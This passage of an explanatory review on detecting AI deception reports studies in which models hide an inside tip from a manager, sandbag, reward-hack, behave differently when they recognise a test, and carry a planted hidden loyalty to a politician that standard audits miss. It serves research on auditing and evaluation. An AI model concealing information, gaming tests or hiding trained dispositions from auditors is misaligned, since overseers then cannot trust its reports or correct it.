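Other results do support a mechanism that responds to the chance of misleading someone. In a simulated trading firm, the models were more inclined to conceal an inside tip when the manager did not already know of it, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. The effect depended heavily on how the question was worded. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positive wording, but 8 and 1 with negative wording.

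It is harder to establish where the strategy comes from. Giving the models the strategy of hiding the source raised concealment by 48 and 24 points over giving them only a goal and a reason to hide the source. Shkolnikov concludes that no existing experiment shows that a model has a deceptive objective of its own, because the prompt or the training data could always have supplied it.

That conclusion seems right, but an auditor does not need to answer the question. If an agent's false reports depend on what the user already knows, it will mislead people most where they check least, whatever the origin of the habit. The earlier question of whether any such mechanism exists does matter, and it also arises outside the laboratory. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had acted against its monitoring but could not rule out that they had merely been too persistent in pursuing their tasks.

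### The comparison with ape language

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI scheming (covertly pursuing misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers collected such episodes without asking how often they would occur by chance. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs. One of Nim's "sentences" was a 16-sign string of repeated requests for an orange.

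Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and uses words such as "pretending" that the evidence does not support. In one study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions. The models did so, but they may simply have been following instructions.

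The newer benchmarks address some of this by reporting rates over hundreds of tasks, and two of them pair each pressured task with a neutral one. But an agent that deceives may still be following instructions. In one DecepEval task, the agent's department requires it to preserve a review's original conclusion without reopening the review, so an agent that hides contrary evidence is at least partly doing what it was told.

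Researchers who run scheming experiments agree that claims about how often a model misbehaves need controls. But they argue that a single case can refute the claim that a model always follows its rules, and that finding such cases is the purpose of red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail). This is a fair defense of anecdotes, as long as nobody later cites them as evidence of frequency.

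The dispute about language is harder to settle. Summerfield and colleagues argue that a model plays many roles, as an actor does, and that we learn little about an actor from seeing him play a villain. Defenders of the language reply that users mostly deal with one role, the default assistant, so that character's behavior is what matters for safety. They add that any definition of strategic deception must mention beliefs, because deceiving someone means making them believe something you don't.

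Hollinsworth and colleagues make "believes" precise by accepting three kinds of evidence that a model believes a statement: the context clearly supports it, the model switches to it when researchers remove the pressure to say otherwise, or the model could have done well in training only by learning it. An action log that includes the tools' replies can supply the first kind. The other two require experiments on the model or knowledge of its training.

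### Agents that recognize a test

All these experiments depend on the agent behaving in a test as it would in use. If it can tell tests from real tasks, logs from tests are a biased sample. Suppose an agent recognizes 80% of tests and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests. It deceives in 2% of the runs it thinks are tests and in 10% of the others. The measured rate in tests would be 3.6%, while the rate in use would be 9.6%. Running more tests would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 9.6%.

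*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that activations distinguish test prompts from ordinary prompts in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs too often stated that it was being tested. But a model can process the two kinds of prompt differently without behaving differently.

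The evidence is mixed on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites tests for scheming in which reasoning about being tested could reduce covert actions, and suppressing that reasoning could increase them. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models had a gap in compliance of more than 1%, and another in which voiced awareness of a test had limited effect. The direction of the bias is also uncertain. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model might behave well because it is being tested, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

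Developers can compare how often a model mentions being tested during safety tests with how often it does so in real use. For the model Beam, the rates were similar except on tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model's silence does not show that it is unaware of being tested.

Real traffic provides a better sample. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took the beginnings of real ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply. The new model mentioned being tested about as rarely as models do in real use. When a type of misbehavior changed in frequency by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set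 of difficult prompts on the same categories.

Its estimates of the rates, however, were no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, where the method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, including tools that depend on outside information. This is a serious limitation for agents, whose runs consist largely of tool calls.

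### Looking for a planted disposition

Researchers can test an audit by training a known disposition into a model and seeing whether auditors find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this with 56 models, training each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and not to confess it. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior, and one correct guess counted as a success.

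The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which had another model write varied texts for the target to continue. Tools that read or altered activations did worse than the best text-based ones, so access to a model's internals is not automatically an advantage.

Success depended on whether the investigator happened to create a situation in which the behavior showed. In ordinary conversation, it identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. When it could also read summaries of longer prepared test conversations, it identified the concern for animal welfare in 37 attempts and the deference in 41. The training method also mattered. The best tool found more than 80% of the behaviors that models had learned from documents describing them, but a far smaller share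 of those learned from examples.

Unlike someone reading logs, these auditors could choose their questions, follow up on odd answers and start again. They also knew there was something to find. An audit of ordinary action logs would therefore probably succeed less often, though neither this experiment nor the next one tested such an audit.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a narrower disposition in their models, a harmful loyalty to one politician that appeared only under particular conditions. The models showed it about 70% of the time under those conditions, but were almost indistinguishable from the original models in ordinary conversations. Auditors using five standard techniques never detected the loyalty without knowing whom it favored, even when they knew what triggered it. When they knew the politician's name, they detected it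 in at most 17% of attempts with any technique on any model.

Even auditors who knew both the politician and the trigger got ambiguous results. Using an automated tool, they drew out the behavior in 40 to 50% of conversations with the three main models, but the smallest model gave similar answers in 70% of conversations before anyone had planted the loyalty.
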